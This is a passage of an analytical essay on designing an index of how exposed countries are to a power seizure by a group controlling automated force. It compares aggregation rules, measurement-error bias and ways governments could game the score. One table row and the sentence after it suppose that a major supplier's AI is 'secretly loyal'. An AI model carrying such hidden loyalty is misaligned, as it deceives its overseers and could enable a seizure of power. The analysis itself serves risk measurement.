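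A seizure score could be dangerously wrong if its zero depends on the sample. Suppose the builder gave A, whose $q$ is 2, a control score of zero because it was the worst country in the sample, and gave 1 to a country with no robots. If the builder then added a country with a $q$ of 10, A's control score would jump to 0.80. Under the formula above, A's overall score would rise from 0.25 to 0.92, although the same group could still take over the country with the same robots. The opposite error is also possible, because the worst country would score zero even in a world where no group had more than a twentieth of the force it needed.

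Zero and the 0.20 cutoff should therefore each describe a situation. Zero could mean, for example, that one group has three times the force it needs. The number of robots needed to fit each description can change. If robots improved so that 500 could do the work of 1,000, A's $q$ would double even if its number of robots stayed the same, and its control score should fall to zero. The builder would then have to publish the revised estimate and recalculate the scores for earlier years in which the old estimate was wrong.

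When data can't supply a number in a formula, a useful approach is to decide what score an example country should get, then solve for the number that produces it. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) did this in *V-Dem Methodology v16* to combine electoral democracy with a further quality, such as deliberation or equality. They decided that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and a perfect 1 for the other quality should get 0.5 overall, which required an exponent of 1.585.

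The allowance of 0.25 comes from a similar decision. It is the score of a country with perfect institutions where one group has overwhelming automated force. People who think that score is too high or too low can say so without arguing about exponents.

### Three designs compared

The formula with the allowance sets a sliding cap on the overall score, at 0.25 above the control score. An alternative is to use the midpoint between the average of all four components and the lowest of the four. Another is to compare countries in pairs, component by component, with a veto that stops any country below 0.20 on control from ranking above one that scores 0.20 or higher.

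The table adds three cases to the running example. Its last column shows only how each country would rank against B, because pairwise comparison does not produce scores.

| | Midpoint of average and minimum | Sliding cap | Pairs with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.41 | 0.35 | Below B |
| Country B | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Country A after its limits on the executive fall to 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.35 | Below B |
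| Perfect except for having no free press | 0.38 | 0.67 | Above B |
| No working institutions, fully divided control | 0.13 | 0 | Below B |

The midpoint is easy to explain, and it changes when any component changes. In Country A, offsetting a one-point loss on control takes a five-point gain on the press, compared with a one-point gain under a plain average. But the midpoint treats every component as potentially decisive, so the country without a free press scores slightly worse than Country A. That ranking is hard to defend when nobody in the country without a free press can direct enough robots for a seizure.

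The sliding cap handles that country better, because only control can trigger it. But once the cap applies, the score no longer depends on institutions, so Country A could lose most of its protection from the courts and still score 0.35. One remedy is to multiply the allowance by the institutional average, which makes the cap $c+0.25I$. Country A would then score 0.33, and would fall to 0.26 if its courts and legislature stopped restraining the executive.

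Comparing pairs has the advantage that a veto cannot be offset. Giving control more than half the weight would also put B first, but the OECD handbook advises against this because control alone would then decide every comparison.

A ranking also doesn't show how much danger each country faces, which is what people most need to know. B would rank above A whether B was safe or only slightly less exposed, and a country whose danger had doubled could keep its rank if everyone else's had doubled too. Pairwise comparisons can also form a circle. In a 1785 example by Condorcet, which the handbook retells, the first option beats the second by 33 to 27, the second beats the third by 42 to 18, and the third beats the first by 35 to 25. One way to break such circles is to choose the complete ranking that agrees most with the pairwise results. Ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so an index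 of the whole world would need a computer search that doesn't check every ranking.

The sliding cap with the scaled allowance seems the best of these options for a score that people will follow over time. The midpoint is a reasonable second choice if the builder doubts that control is the right component to single out.

### V-Dem's mixture of a sum and a product

V-Dem already publishes a well-known index that limits offsetting without ruling it out. Its Electoral Democracy Index combines five scores between 0 and 1, for elected officials ($E$), clean elections ($C$), freedom of association ($A$), suffrage ($U$) and freedom of expression ($X$):

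$$\text{EDI}=\frac{1}{2}\,(E\times C\times A\times U\times X)+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{8}+\frac{C}{4}+\frac{A}{4}+\frac{U}{8}+\frac{X}{4}\right)$$

The product is zero if any of the five components is zero, so it treats each one as necessary. The sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Coppedge and colleagues think both ideas are right. The product reflects the fact that universal suffrage hardly matters if the election is fraudulent. The sum reflects the fact that Switzerland before 1971, where women couldn't vote in national elections but people could organize and protest, was still more democratic than Italy under Mussolini. Coppedge and colleagues had no strong reason to prefer either half of the formula, so they weighted the two equally.

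A seizure score could copy this structure, but the result is less helpful than it looks. For the four components of the running example, half the product plus half the plain average gives

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.077+0.713}{2}\approx0.39\qquad\text{B: }\frac{0.179+0.650}{2}\approx0.41$$

B is barely ahead because a product also gives a low score to a country that is average on everything. Four scores of 0.65 multiply to 0.18, and a fifth score of 0.65 would lower the product to 0.12. The geometric mean raises B's score back to 0.65, but it also raises A's to 0.62, so the gap stays small.

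Coppedge and colleagues report that scores from their formula correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with scores from a pure product, a pure sum and several other mixtures. They attribute this to strong correlations among most of the components. Countries with clean elections usually also have free speech, so few look like Country A. The formulas may not agree as closely for a score that includes control of robots.

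They also found that the more a formula relies on multiplication, the closer its scores are to zero. A label such as "low vulnerability" would therefore need a new boundary whenever the formula changed. Skaaning and Hudson, for example, call a score above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. If Country B scored 0.65 on everything, V-Dem's mixture would give it a score close to "low".

### Turning a cutoff into a band

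Some builders will still want a fixed cap, like the earlier one that limited a country to 0.20 if it scored below 0.20 on control. The trouble was the jump at the cutoff. A builder can spread that jump over a band, such as control scores from 0.10 to 0.30. Let

$$\lambda=\frac{c-0.10}{0.20}$$

inside the band, with $\lambda$ equal to 0 below it and 1 above it. If $\bar{x}$ is the plain average and is higher than the cap, the score is

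$$S=(1-\lambda)\times0.20+\lambda\bar{x}$$

The table applies this to a country with A's institutions.

| Control score | Sharp cutoff at 0.20 | Band from 0.10 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A measurement difference of 0.02 around the cutoff now changes the result by 0.06 instead of 0.54. The band's width should depend on how precisely inspectors can measure control. If their typical error is 0.1, a band that reaches 0.1 on either side of the cutoff is a sensible minimum.

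The band gives some dangerous countries too much credit. In a country with a true control score of 0.15, a group has more than enough robots to seize power, but the country scores 0.33 with the band instead of 0.20. A cautious builder can shift the band to 0.20–0.40, so that every country below the original cutoff still gets the full cap. The sliding cap needs no band, because a change of 0.02 in the control score never changes the result by more than 0.02.

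### How measurement error biases a minimum

Random errors lower Country B's expected minimum from 0.65 to about 0.55, and the bias grows with the number of components. The table again assumes that every component has a true score of 0.65 and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Components in the minimum | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
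| 4 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 |

Adding components makes the bias worse, even if each new one is as good as the rest. A builder who splits "free press" into six detailed measures and scores each country by its lowest component will make balanced countries look more vulnerable without learning anything new about them.

This bias barely affects Country A, because its control score is so far below its other scores that errors will almost never change which component is lowest. Its expected minimum stays at about 0.10, while noise lowers B's, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 0.55 to 0.45.

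The midpoint design has half of the bias, so B's expected score is 0.60 instead of 0.65. Under the sliding cap, B's expected score stays at 0.65 because that rule compares only two numbers, and B's numbers, 0.65 and 0.90, are far apart. The bias returns for countries whose two numbers are close. If B's control score were 0.40, both numbers would be 0.65 and B's expected score would be about 0.60.

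Better data reduce the bias, and halving the errors in the data halves it. Whoever builds the score can also estimate the bias by simulation, then either publish the estimate or subtract it from the penalty.

### Simulating and publishing the results

A Monte Carlo simulation recalculates the index thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. The OECD handbook recommends varying everything at once, so that each run randomly selects how to fill in missing data, how to scale and weight the components, and which aggregation rule to use. The builder can then report each country's range of ranks and the average number of places countries move from the original ranking.

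This is good advice for errors in the data, but a seizure score should keep the aggregation rules separate. If the typical error in each component is 0.1, the chance that B comes out safer than A is about 19% under the plain average, 99% under the midpoint and over 99% under the sliding cap. In a simulation that used each rule a third of the time, B would come out safer in about 72% of runs. That figure mostly reflects a disagreement about whether institutions can offset centralized control, which more runs would not resolve, but readers could mistake it for moderate uncertainty about the two countries.

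In the handbook's technology index, with equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks 5th out of 23 countries under a plain average, 9th under pairwise comparison and 16th under a geometric mean. Reporting only the average rank of 10th would hide that the country's position depends on how far the method lets strengths offset weaknesses.

The published entry for a country should therefore show its components, what limits its score, and the results under rival rules.

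| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the executive | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Free press and civil society | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Professional norms | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Division of control | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| **What limits the score** | **Control of robots** | **Institutions** |
| Plain average | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Midpoint of average and minimum | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Sliding cap | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.65 |
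| Sliding cap if the largest supplier's AI is secretly loyal | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A's score ranges from 0.10 to 0.71 depending on the rule, and that range is useful information. B's score is the same under every rule in the table, but it depends heavily on whether one supplier is trustworthy.

Displays of this kind already exist. International IDEA publishes margins of error with most of its separate scores for aspects of democracy. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard of risks from AI models, with settings for the worst case and the average. In one set of its results, Google gets an A+ on one test of harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons and a D− on another, a difference that its B− for the category does not show.

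If the builder publishes several results, governments will quote whichever one makes them look best. The builder should therefore name one rule in advance as the basis for the main score and give the reasons for choosing it. Readers can then use the other results to see how much the score would change if they rejected those reasons.

### Choosing a rule for its use

The best rule also depends on what people will do with the score. If the score is meant to trigger an inspection, a missed warning matters more than a false alarm. The reverse is true if the score decides whether a country may buy weapons or receive aid.

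Suppose an index covers 100 countries. Five have a true control score of 0.10, and the other 95 have 0.40. The index issues a warning whenever the measured score falls below a cutoff, and the measurement error is again 0.1.

| Warning cutoff | Dangerous countries missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 15 |

Raising the cutoff avoids about 0.7 missed warnings and adds about 13 false alarms, or 19 false alarms for each missed warning it prevents. This is worthwhile if missing a country where one group could seize power is more than 19 times as bad as inspecting a safe country. That seems likely, as long as inspections are cheap and people keep taking the warnings seriously.

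A warning system can avoid the question of offsetting by issuing separate warnings for control and institutions instead of combining them. The lower of the two control scores, which assumes a disloyal supplier, could trigger a request for an audit before anyone announces that the country is in danger.

Rankings need more caution because newspapers will report that a country has fallen four places even if the drop is within the margin of error. A sliding cap or a midpoint suits a ranking better than a sharp cutoff. Grouping countries into three or four bands would also imply less false precision than numbering them from 1 to 100. The bias in the minimum also matters more in a ranking, because it mainly hurts balanced countries in the middle of the table.

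A government that wants to reduce its own vulnerability also needs to know which reform would help most. In Country A, dividing command so that the largest group could direct 1,000 robots instead of 2,000 would raise the control score from 0.10 to 0.20 and the overall score by 0.10. Making the press completely free would add less than 0.01 to the overall score, even with the allowance scaled to institutions. The plain average would not help the government choose, because either reform would raise it by 0.025.

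Once money or weapons depend on the score, governments will also try to improve it without becoming safer. A president could add four officials to the list of people who must approve a deployment and appoint his relatives to all four posts. He could split one robot command into five and keep the only password to all of them. Such a score should therefore count an approval only if the approver can refuse without losing the job, and count a division of command only after inspectors have seen the machines reject an order from the wrong person.
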